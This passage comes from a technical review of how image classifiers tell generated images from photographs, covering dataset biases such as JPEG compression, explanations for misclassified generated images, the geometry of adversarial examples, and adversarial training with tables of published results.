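| Central 4 by 4 pixels, not shrunk | 96.3% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Heavily blurred face | 74.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
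| Edge map | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Face mask (regions such as nose and hair) | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 keypoints | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

For StyleGAN2, a classifier given sixteen neighbouring pixels from the centre of the face reaches 96.3% accuracy, while one given sixteen pixels that summarise the whole face reaches 58.4%. Most, but not all, of what identifies a StyleGAN2 face as generated is therefore in its fine detail.

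Rafi and colleagues treat scores of 50% to 55% as chance. With 28,000 test images, however, the standard deviation of a guessing classifier's accuracy is only 0.3 points, so even 52.6% from a single pixel is far above chance. The real and generated faces probably differ slightly in average colour or brightness. The score implies a distance of only about 0.05 between the two sets, but they are not identical even at a single pixel.

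Altering both sets in the same way can't increase the distance between them, because a classifier for the original images could apply the alteration first. Each score in the table is therefore also a lower bound on how well the unaltered faces can be told apart. If a score rises when more information is removed, the classifier given more information must have missed some of the differences. In a smaller experiment with CelebA faces and DCGAN, increasing an already extreme blur raised one classifier's accuracy from 93.4% to 96.2%, so the lower score had underestimated the difference.

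The face masks and keypoints look like the best evidence of a difference in content, since they contain no texture or colour, but traces in the pixels could still affect them. Other neural networks produced them from the full images, and a trace might make such a network draw the edge of the hair slightly differently on generated faces, even if the hair had a natural shape. The final classifier could then pick up this difference from the masks. Edge maps have a similar weakness, because an edge detector responds to fine texture as well as to outlines.

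Researchers could rule this out by adding a faint trace to half of the real photographs, computing masks for all of them and checking whether a classifier can tell the halves apart. Rafi and colleagues don't report such a control. Their results from shrunken images are less open to this objection, because they involve no second network and shrinking removes most fine patterns.

They conclude that generated images are "much more different from real than we are used to think". Their experiments show differences at many levels, from single patches of skin to the coarse layout of a face, but don't show that the differences in layout are large. For StyleGAN2, the 4 by 4 result implies a distance of at least 0.17, which is consistent with two sets of faces that mostly overlap. The true distance could be larger, but nobody has shown this.

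### File formats, compression and size

Most photographs are JPEG files, while many generators save their images as PNG. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and rounds off detail within each, which leaves a regular pattern, whereas PNG keeps every pixel unchanged. A classifier trained to separate photographs from generated images can therefore learn to recognise JPEG compression, and its accuracy may be mistaken for evidence about the generator.

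In one collection of FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN faces, a program could separate the two sets using only the file header, without reading the pixels. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that all the photographs shared one JPEG quantisation table (the numbers that set how coarsely the compression rounds) and all the generated faces shared a different one. The paper's results therefore can't show how much of its detectors' success comes from generation and how much from compression.

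This kind of bias can also make a detector seem to improve when heavy compression damages the images, as *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes. In that test, the photographs were already JPEGs and the generated images were PNGs, so the added compression at first did less harm to the photographs. First saving all the images as JPEGs at the same high quality halved the apparent improvement, and most of what remained came from BigGAN's images. *BIAS-ID* (2026) says that such a biased detector's answers may depend mainly on how compressed an image is.

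GenImage, a popular dataset for training detectors, pairs ImageNet photographs with images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and other generators. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on it learn to use differences in JPEG compression and image size between the real and generated images. Removing these differences raised accuracy across generators by more than 11 percentage points for two detector designs, presumably because the detectors had to learn cues that more than one generator shares.

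Rafi and colleagues also used GenImage. Its photographs were JPEGs, typically about 500 by 375 pixels, while its generated images were square PNGs of 512 by 512 pixels, or 1,024 by 1,024 for Midjourney. To reduce these differences, they cropped the photographs to squares, shrank all the images to 256 by 256 and saved them as PNGs. This gave the files the same format and size but left other differences. Saving a JPEG as a PNG preserves the marks of the earlier compression. The images also shrank by different amounts, which affects fine detail differently. The cropped photographs typically shrank to about two thirds of their width, Stable Diffusion's images to half and Midjourney's to a quarter.

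As a control, Rafi and colleagues trained the same network to separate two random halves of the photographs. This checks for some faults in the procedure, but it can't show whether the network relies on differences in compression and resizing, because both halves have been through the same compression and resizing. A better control would shrink the generated images to the photographs' original size and compress them to a similar quality before the processing steps applied to both sets.

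They also recompressed both sets. At a JPEG quality of 50 out of 100, the classifiers still scored 92.7% to 97.5%, depending on the generator. This makes it less likely that the classifiers relied on a simple compression cue, but doesn't exclude it, since one round of compression doesn't always erase the marks of an earlier one.

Compression is unlikely to explain the classifier's accuracy on very small images. When all GenImage pictures were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, the classifier still separated photographs from Stable Diffusion 1.4's images with 80.9% accuracy, and from Midjourney's with 69.1%. With only one pixel per image, accuracy was still 68.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 52.6% for StyleGAN2's faces. StyleGAN2 was trained to imitate FFHQ, but the text-to-image models received only the names of ImageNet classes as prompts. Part of the gap between generated and real images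 is therefore probably in the choice of scenes and colours, which more detailed prompts might change.

If the generator has learned from the same files as the classifier, and those photographs contain faint JPEG compression marks, a perfect generator would reproduce the marks. A generator that leaves them out has failed to match the distribution, although few users would care about this failure. This applies to the ImageNet models that You and colleagues tested, provided that the developers prepared the training photographs in the same way.

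Differences in file format don't explain every detector's success. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a detector retrained entirely on PNG files, with photographs from official PNG releases. Its accuracy stayed high on PNG images and on versions compressed to JPEG at two quality levels. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't need a difference in file type, though some of the photographs may have been JPEGs before they were released as PNGs.

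Researchers can remove known biases by preparing the real and generated images in the same way, though this doesn't protect against biases nobody has thought of. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves all its images as JPEG with identical settings. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes training sets that pair photographs with reconstructions of them, so that both show the same content.

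### The visual habits of text-to-image models

Comparing generators with each other avoids much of this trouble, because their images can have the same size, format and prompts. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) generated four pictures of every ImageNet class with each of FLUX.2, HiDream-O1, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image. They trained a ResNet-50 on 800 classes to identify which model made each picture and tested it on the other 200. Its accuracy, rounded to two decimals, was 100%, where guessing would give 25%. People who had to choose between two of the models were right 62.61% of the time.

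The study compares generators with one another, not with photographs, but it shows what kinds of differences a classifier can find once the files are alike. Texture was the strongest cue, and 38 simple measurements of it were enough for 99.76% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 100% after Peng and colleagues passed all the images through the same compression network, so the differences did not come only from the final step that turns compressed data into pixels. Even at 2 by 2 pixels, a ResNet-50 identified the right generator 84.74% of the time.

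The models also differ in the content of their images. Qwen-Image makes the main object larger than the others, and HunyuanImage tends towards a wider field of view. To study backgrounds, Peng and colleagues had vision-language models describe each image, then trained a simple classifier on the descriptions alone. It identified the source with up to 71.78% accuracy. Mentions of windows and bricks pointed to HiDream, warm colours to FLUX.2, sunlight to HunyuanImage, and dark or green backgrounds to Qwen-Image. A hidden pixel pattern is unlikely to make three different captioning models mention bricks, so the descriptions are more convincing evidence of a difference in content than masks or depth maps, which could retain traces of such a pattern.

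People can learn to use some of these cues. With a one-sentence hint to compare style, texture and background, a new group of participants reached 71.64%.

In a smaller test, Peng and colleagues used images from four commercial services, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Grok Imagine, with only 157 training images from each. A ResNet-50 identified the service 69.58% of the time, while a small network given the texture measurements reached 98.33%. As with CIFAR-10, the lower score reflects what the classifier could learn from its training data, not how similar the images are. The services may also process their images differently before delivery, so some of the texture may not come from the generators.

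Peng and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifiers could only attribute each photograph to one of four image generators, with no option for a real photograph. The ResNet-50 assigned 89.16% of its probability to FLUX.2, but this is weak evidence that FLUX.2 makes the most lifelike images. The file format may have affected the result, since the photographs were saved as JPEG and the generated images as PNG. Classifiers that used other information also favoured different models. Those using texture and colour measurements favoured HiDream, and those using object masks favoured HunyuanImage. Even if photographs resemble FLUX.2's images more than those of the other three models, they could still be easy to tell apart from FLUX.2's images.

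## Does a misclassified image show a fault in the generator or in the classifier?

A single misclassified image doesn't show whether the generator or the classifier is at fault, because a poorly generated image, a weak classifier and an unusual scene can all lead to the same wrong label. Asking people what they see and testing the classifier on matching photographs can separate these causes. Finding misclassified images by searching for them doesn't by itself show a fault in the generator. Even if the generator matched reality perfectly and the classifier were right 99% of the time, at least half of the latent codes would lie fairly close to one that produces a misclassified image.

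### Four explanations

CLIP labels the bench in the swimming pool "swimming trunks". There are four main explanations for an error like this, and different observations would support each:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The generator drew the wrong thing | People who haven't seen the prompt don't call the object a bench |
| The generator left traces that photographs lack | CLIP labels a matching photograph correctly, but not after someone adds the trace to it |
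| The generator drew a valid but rare scene | CLIP makes the same error on photographs of benches in pools, which ordinary test sets hardly ever contain |
| The classifier relies on a cue such as background or texture | The error follows the cue: CLIP also answers "swimming trunks" for a chair in a pool, and answers "bench" once the pool is gone |

The classifier is free of fault only under the first explanation. The second involves faults in both programs, since the generator's image is unrealistic but people still see a bench. Under the third and fourth, the generator has done what the user asked.

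The third and fourth explanations often apply together. The cue causes the error, and nobody noticed it earlier because such images are rare. Both explanations probably apply to Metzen and colleagues' orange minivans, since classifiers also mislabelled photographs of them.

A real photograph used for comparison has to match the generated image in everything except its source. Vendrow and colleagues' generated images of plates in the grass were misclassified mainly because the plates were empty, so comparing them with a photograph of a full plate in the grass would have wrongly suggested that the generator was at fault.

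### Shortcut cues

A shortcut cue is a feature that usually accompanies a class but doesn't define it, such as the ocean behind a shark. A classifier can rely on one and still do very well on photographs. Suppose it labels every image that shows a pool "swimming trunks", and one in 1,000 photographs of benches shows a pool. The shortcut causes errors on only 0.1% of bench photographs, and a test with 50 of them has about a 5% chance of including at least one that shows a pool. If someone generates images of well-drawn benches and puts half of the benches in pools, the classifier gets that half wrong.

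*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a 2019 theory by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that people don't perceive. If a classifier relies on a fine texture that real benches have and the generator doesn't reproduce, the second and fourth explanations are both true. The fault then can't be assigned to just one program, because improving either would remove the error.

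### How the two error rates are related

As before, p(x) is the probability of an image x in reality, q(x) is its probability under the generator, and the correct answer for each image is its human label.

Now suppose that no image is more than C times as likely under the generator as in reality, so q(x) ≤ C × p(x) for every x. Adding up the probabilities of all the images that the classifier gets wrong gives

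error on generated images ≤ C × error on real images.

For example, if 50% of photographs and 70% of generated images show tidy scenes, the rest show cluttered ones, and the images differ in no other way, then C is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. A classifier that gets 2% of tidy scenes and 10% of cluttered ones wrong has an error rate of 6% on photographs. The bound for generated images is therefore 1.4 × 6% = 8.4%. The actual rate is 4.4%, because more of the generated images show tidy scenes, which the classifier gets wrong less often. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) proved a more general version of this bound in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*.

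The bound can't be much tighter without further assumptions. Mansour and colleagues showed this by constructing a second distribution that makes every misclassified image more likely and every other image less likely. Filtering can have the same effect. If a classifier gets 4% of photographs wrong, keeping only those makes each one 25 times as likely and raises the error rate to 25 × 4% = 100%.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on C. If a classifier, judged against human labels, gets 5% of photographs and 20% of unselected generated images wrong, then C must be at least 4. The generator must therefore produce some misclassified images at least four times as often as they occur in reality.

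C depends only on the most overproduced image, so one extreme image can change it a lot. Another case of Mansour and colleagues' result uses the average of q(x)/p(x) over the generated images instead. If that average is 4 and the error on photographs is 1%, the error on generated images is at most √(4 × 0.01) = 20%. This bound is looser when the ratios are all similar, but a few extreme images affect it less.

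Both versions of the bound become useless when photographs and generated images are almost separable. Suppose a real-vs-generated classifier is right 99.95% of the time on each set, which is about as accurate as the best one for telling ImageNet photographs from U-ViT images. The images it labels as generated make up 99.95% of the generator's output and 0.05% of photographs, so C is at least 1,999. If the image classifier has a 5% error rate on photographs, the bound on its error rate on generated images is almost 10,000%.

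If some generated images could never occur as photographs, no finite C exists. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, handle such images with a separate term. Applied to a single classifier, the idea gives

error on generated images ≤ C × error on real images + share of generated images that never occur in reality,

where C now covers only images that do occur. If every generated image contains a trace that no photograph has, the last term is 100%. A classifier could then be right on every photograph and wrong on every generated image.

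Classifiers trained on photographs label most images from recent generators correctly, probably because they ignore many of the differences between generated and real images. For example, if slightly blurring an image changes neither the classifier's answer nor the human label, C can be calculated after blurring both the generated and the real images. Blurring removes fine traces, so C may become much smaller. Because nobody knows exactly what a deep network ignores, this can't guarantee good results, though it helps explain them.

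### Why a perfect generator could still produce fooling images

Suppose a generator reproduces the real distribution exactly. Each latent code consists of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A recognition classifier gets 1% of the generated images wrong, as it does with photographs. How far is a typical code from the nearest one whose image the classifier gets wrong?

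The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an upper limit. Write Φ(t) for the probability that one such random number is below t. If a set of codes has probability Φ(a), then the codes within a distance r of that set have a total probability of at least

Φ(a + r).

Here the set contains the codes that lead to errors. Its probability is 1%, so a = −2.33. Setting r = 2.33 gives Φ(0) = 50%, so at least half of all codes lie within a distance of 2.33 from a code that leads to an error. With r = 4.66, the share is at least 99%.

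These distances are short, since a code of 100 such numbers has a length of about √100 = 10 and two random codes are about √200 ≈ 14 apart.

For a given error rate, no arrangement of the errors, such as many small pockets, puts them farther from a typical code than having them all on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the classifier fails whenever the first number in the code exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Half of all codes have a first number above 0, so increasing that number by less than 2.33 is enough to reach an error.

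Cutting the classifier's error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance, from 2.33 to 4.75. Making the codes longer doesn't change these figures, but it puts random codes farther apart. For example, a diffusion model's starting noise for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, so two random starting points are about 78 apart.

A successful search therefore doesn't prove a distribution gap, even if it works from most starting codes. Transfer to a second classifier doesn't prove one either, because if two classifiers get the same 0.1% of images wrong, at least half of all codes lie within a distance of 3.09 of an error they share.

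The argument has limits:

- It shows that errors are nearby, but not that a search will find them. Trying every direction in 100 dimensions is impossible, so real searches need gradients or luck.
- It measures the change to the code. A move of 2.33 might slightly thicken a pen stroke or turn a 5 into a 3.
- It treats all classes together. If the generator takes a class label and the search keeps that label fixed, the inequality applies to each class separately, and a class without errors has none to find.
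- It needs normally distributed codes. Text prompts have no such distribution, so the result doesn't cover searches over prompts.

Actual generators do differ from reality, as the real-vs-generated classifiers show. The fooling images simply aren't what proves it.

### A changed prediction is not always an error

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extended this kind of argument from codes to images by assuming that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the code by a distance r changes the image by at most L × r, for some constant L. If no predicted class covers more than half of the images, then a change of size η or less is enough to alter the prediction for at least this share of them:

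1 − 1.25 × e^(−(η/L)²/2).

With η = 2L, the share is 83%. This holds for any classifier. If L is 1 and the images are scaled to have the same average length as the codes, about 10, a change of 2L is a fifth of the average image's length.

The result concerns the distance to a changed prediction, which can be much shorter than the distance to an error. With ten equally common classes, at least half of all codes lie within 0.36 of a changed prediction. The corresponding distance to an error is 2.33 when the error rate is 1%. Even a classifier that made no errors would change its predictions at the borders between classes.

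Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, make the same point about Fawzi and colleagues' result. A changed prediction is an error if the first prediction was right and the change is too small to alter the true label, but a search through latent codes doesn't guarantee both conditions.

Fawzi and colleagues recognise that the smoothness assumption is the weak point of their argument. Their result applies to any classifier, including a person assigning labels. If small changes don't fool people, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and high-dimensional. A generator with a separate function for each class, for example, may have no smooth path from a 3 to a 5.

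They tested the theory with a DCGAN whose codes have 100 numbers, using three classifiers for each dataset. The table gives the size of change that is enough to alter the prediction for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of a code or an image:

| Dataset and kind of change | Theoretical maximum | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, latent code | 1.6% | 0.61% to 0.66% |
| SVHN, image, staying within the generator's output | 36% | 3.1% to 3.3% |
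| SVHN, image, any pixel change | 36% | 0.39% to 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, latent code | 1.6% | 0.25% to 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, image, staying within the generator's output | 10% | 0.48% to 0.83% |
| CIFAR-10, image, any pixel change | 10% | 0.02% to 0.2% |

The classifiers came within a factor of about two to six of the maximum for latent codes and were at least a factor of ten below it for images. Geometry may therefore explain much of why small changes to the code alter predictions, but it leaves most of the sensitivity to pixel changes unexplained.

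Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, studied actual errors instead of changed predictions. They trained and tested classifiers on BigGAN images of ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For a classifier with a 15% error rate, their theory implied that an attacker who could make limited changes to the pixels could raise the rate to at least 20%. Under an attack with the same limit, the best classifier they trained misclassified 72% of the images. Searches restricted to the generator's own images found far fewer errors, though such searches are difficult and may have missed some.

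They conclude that earlier claims that adversarial examples are inevitable "do not apply to real image distributions". That goes a little too far, since their data came from a GAN and a theoretical limit of 20% doesn't prove that anyone can build a classifier that reaches it. But their method tends to underestimate L, and a larger L would lower the 20%, so the estimate is unlikely to have exaggerated the gap between theory and practice.

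### Errors on data without a distribution gap

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses data whose true distribution is known exactly. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which one. A search for misclassified points can stay on the sphere a point belongs to, so any error it finds must be the classifier's fault.

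A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search still found errors on the inner sphere, on average only 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that if a classifier has a 1% error rate in n dimensions, a typical point is within about 2.33/√n of an error. For 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. Networks of very different sizes came close to the theoretical maximum distance for their error rates, so on this data the only way to move errors much farther away is to make far fewer of them.

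A second, simpler network was capable of solving the task perfectly, and it did so with unlimited training data. With a million training examples, most of its 500 key values were wrong, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Training reduces the average loss, which can fall even as the loss on the worst cases rises.

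The spheres also show how a classifier that relies on shortcuts can still do well in testing. In 2,000 dimensions, a classifier can ignore 62% of the input and still have an estimated error rate below one in a billion. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses all the relevant input. The analogy with backgrounds is loose, though, because a bench and a pool are not equally informative, unlike the directions on a sphere.

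Images are probably not much like spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network's errors were only 1.3 away on average, even though its error rate was lower, at 0.7%. The digits vary mostly in a few directions, so errors can be kept away from most of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes the sphere result as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

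Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give a more general objection. They proved that if the images of each class occupy small regions that are well separated from those of other classes, a classifier exists that resists small changes to the images. They also proved that such a classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in this way to some degree. They argue that natural images probably are concentrated like this, because people are quite robust to such changes. Their proof doesn't give a general way to find the robust classifier.

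This objection affects claims about small changes to images, but not the example with 100-number codes, which requires no assumption about how images are arranged. If the classes are well separated, a small change to a code may cause a large change in the image.

### Errors inside and outside the data manifold

The data manifold is the set of images that the real distribution can produce, usually a thin, complicated surface in the space of all pixel grids. An image of a letter with faint static on its plain background lies off this surface if real images of letters never have such static. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked whether adversarial examples lie on or off the manifold.

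They built a dataset with a known manifold, consisting of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They first attacked a classifier by changing pixels, then found the nearest image on the manifold to each attacked one. It was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image nearly straight off the manifold.

A second search varied only position, angle and the other settings, so every result was a proper letter. This search also found errors, though they were much harder to find. With more training data, the classifier made fewer errors on ordinary test images and the second search succeeded less often, but pixel attacks on ordinary classifiers succeeded about as often as before.

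Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors, like those on a test set. This helps distinguish two weaknesses of a classifier. If training on more photographs of the same kind reduces an error, the classifier probably hadn't learned enough about its classes. Otherwise, the cause may be a pixel pattern that photographs never contain.

The result is hard to transfer to real photographs, because nobody knows their manifold. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, Stutz and colleagues used generators as a substitute. This assumes that generated images match real ones, which is the question here, since a generator's images can contain traces that no photograph has. They acknowledge that some of their generated letters were not truly on the manifold, and most of the faces weren't very realistic. The link with test error was also weaker for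 clothing. Only the results for letters with a known manifold don't depend on how well a generator matches real data.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues place the fault in the classifier. They studied its "perceptual manifold" for a class, the set of all inputs that it assigns to the class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample this set, they started from random static and changed the pixels until the classifier's confidence in the class was high enough.

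They measured the size of the set by its participation ratio, which estimates the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...).

The ratio is exactly 10 when ten variances are equal and the rest are zero. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even for a prompt of random letters.

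The term "exponential misalignment" describes this mismatch between classifiers and people, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the region that a classifier labels "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it, and a tiny change can turn the prediction into "cat".

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted pixel attacks better had lower ratios, and their regions lay farther from random static. The most robust networks still had ratios of about 250. Nearly all the samples looked like static, but some were recognisable in a few classes with unusually low ratios, such as horse and deer.

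Part of this pattern may come from the method. The starting static varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a classifier is so fragile that a tiny change to the static is enough, the samples will still vary in nearly all those directions. A high ratio may therefore be a result of fragility instead of its cause, and a correlation between the ratio and the distance is partly built into the method. Starting from photographs gave similar distances. This supports the finding that fragile networks have nearby regions, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the fragility.

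The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of about 10 comes from existing photographs, while the classifier's figure covers every input it would accept. People would also accept drawings of dogs, or dogs behind faint static. Nobody has measured the dimension of that larger set, but it would surely be higher than 10. People would still, however, reject the pure static that the classifiers accept.

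These measurements fit Collins and colleagues' account of guided diffusion, in which a faint pattern is enough to change how a classifier labels an image of an ordinary-looking mushroom. They are less relevant to the image of the bench in the pool, which nobody altered to fool a classifier.

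## Can classifiers be trained to resist such images?

Researchers can train a classifier to label most fooling images of one particular kind correctly, which sometimes also slightly improves its accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, the best-studied methods protect against small pixel changes, and the usual tests of these methods don't include images with new content.

### How adversarial training works

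Adversarial training takes a few labelled images, uses PGD to find a small change to each that sharply raises the network's loss, and then adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the changed images. The labels stay the same. Training repeats this many thousands of times. With f for the network, y for the correct label and L for the loss, the goal is to minimise

the sum over training images x of the largest value of L(f(x′), y) among all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

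For the small images in CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255 per pixel, about 3% of the range from black to white. Finding each change typically takes ten PGD steps, which multiplies the computation for a training step by about nine, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Adversarial training, like the certified defences, covers only images very close to known ones. Turning the white wall behind a bench into blue water changes many pixels by far more than the permitted 3%, so the training does not cover the bench in the pool. Adversarial training even made Dunn and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers less robust to coarse changes, and NatADiff's images fooled adversarially trained classifiers about as often as ordinary ones. A high score against small perturbations is therefore no evidence that a classifier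 resists unrestricted adversarial examples.

### Training on the fooling images

The obvious remedy is to add the fooling images to the training set with their intended labels. Poursaeed and colleagues did this with their StyleGAN images, keeping only those that fooled the classifier within ten steps, to avoid unrealistic pictures. They also retrained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' GAN search. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining, on ordinary test images and on fooling images from the same kind of search:

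| Source of fooling images | Dataset | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Fooling images, before | Fooling images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| StyleGAN | CelebA-HQ (faces) | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GAN search | MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 12.8% | 84.5% |
| GAN search | SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 86.4% |
| GAN search | CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 16.2% | 85.9% |

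The large gains on fooling images apply only to the attack used in training. Poursaeed and colleagues don't state whether they ran a new search against the retrained classifiers. The original classifiers scored 0.0% on the StyleGAN images because the search continued until it fooled them, and the same kind of search might bring the retrained ones close to zero.

Retraining with the altered StyleGAN images raised accuracy on ordinary images by about half a point. Poursaeed and colleagues credit the realism of the images, but any extra training images might have had this effect. Training another classifier on unaltered StyleGAN images would have shown whether it mattered that the images were misclassified.

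Retraining on the GAN search's images lowered accuracy on ordinary images, raising the error on MNIST from 0.5% to 1.8%. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that this happened because the generated images are less like real ones. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since the workers in Song and colleagues' study had rejected 9% to 16% of comparable images. If the search turns a 5 into a 3 and the training set still labels it "5", the classifier is trained to label a 3 as a 5.

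*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) compares training on adversarially altered images with training on randomly altered ones, a control that Poursaeed and colleagues' experiment lacks. The adversarial method, AdvMix, first finds the StyleGAN variables that reproduce a training photograph of a face. It keeps the variables for coarse features, such as pose, and searches for values of the fine ones, which mainly affect colour, that make the classifier mislabel the image. The classifier then trains on the altered image with the photograph's original label. The control, RandMix, picks the fine variables at random.

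They tested every classifier on ordinary CelebA photographs, for smiling and three other attributes that they left unnamed because of their sensitive connotations:

| Training method | Smiling | Attribute 1 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 96.49% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes up to 4/255 | 91.11% | 95.34% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes up to 8/255 | 89.29% | 95.22% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
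| RandMix | 90.36% | 96.70% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 97.56% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

AdvMix did best on all four attributes and cut the classification error for smiling by 21%. It beat RandMix by 0.9 to 3.1 points, so searching for difficult styles helped more than extra variety alone. Adversarial training against pixel changes lowered accuracy in seven of eight cases.

A search is most useful when the generator seldom produces some kind of variation. Gowal and colleagues showed this with a dataset of coloured digits in which colour was a misleading cue to the class. When 99.9% of StyleGAN's training digits were red, a simple classifier trained with RandMix recognised 53.56% of test digits in random colours, and one trained with AdvMix recognised 85.00%. When StyleGAN was trained on evenly coloured digits, RandMix was slightly better, at 88.55% against 85.07%. The search could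 find the rare green and blue digits because the generator was able to produce them, and it would have missed any colours outside the generator's range.

AdvMix also requires knowing which features can be altered without changing the label. Altering the colours of a face is safe for a smile detector, but not for a hair-colour classifier.

### What helped on ImageNet-D

ImageNet-D is a harder test of a remedy because its images show new scenes and have fooled several classifiers. Zhang and colleagues first tried four kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training photographs, such as by changing textures or adding noise. All four made a ResNet-50 more robust to ordinary damage such as blur, but none helped on ImageNet-D, where the model scored 10.22% without augmentation and 8.75% to 10.09% with it.

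This is stronger evidence against augmentation than it may seem. A ResNet-50 helped select the images, so a network that made different mistakes from an ordinary ResNet-50 should have scored higher. The augmented networks apparently still made most of the same mistakes.

Larger networks didn't reliably help either. The transformer ViT-L/16 scored 9.27%, lower than the smaller ViT-B/16 at 12.0%, though it was also less accurate on ImageNet photographs. The newer designs Swin and ConvNeXt did better than an ordinary ViT on unusual backgrounds but slightly worse on unusual textures and materials. A ConvNeXt first trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection of photographs, improved on all three parts of the test, most on backgrounds.

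The largest gain came from training on generated images that were easy to classify. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet photographs plus either more ImageNet photographs or Stable Diffusion images that all the surrogates had labelled correctly:

| Extra training images | ImageNet (photographs) | ObjectNet (photographs) | ImageNet-D (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
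| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.6% |
| More ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.4% |
| Easy generated images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training on the generated images instead of extra photographs raised accuracy by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D but by only 1.3 points on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of real objects in unusual settings. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 3.2 points. Most of the gain on ImageNet-D may therefore come from learning how these classes look in Stable Diffusion's images. The small gain on ObjectNet is better evidence that the network learned something about unusual scenes.

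### Generated images as extra data for adversarial training

Adversarial training against small perturbations needs a lot of data, so researchers have also used generated images to supply more. One experiment measured robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a classifier still labels correctly after AutoAttack has changed their pixels within the limit. Without generated images, a network's robust accuracy peaked at 54.4% early in training, then fell to 45.3% because the network was overfitting its 50,000 training photographs. With a million generated images added, it reached about 63% and stayed there (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*).

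The idea had already worked with an older diffusion model in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021). The generator learned only from CIFAR-10's own training photographs, and an ordinary classifier labelled its images. The next table follows the best results on CIFAR-10, all tested on photographs with pixel changes of up to 8/255:

| Study | Generated images | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy |
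|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result without extra data | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Gains on ImageNet were much smaller at first. In the 2021 study, adding generated images raised a ResNet-152's robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30%.

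### Why imperfect images can help

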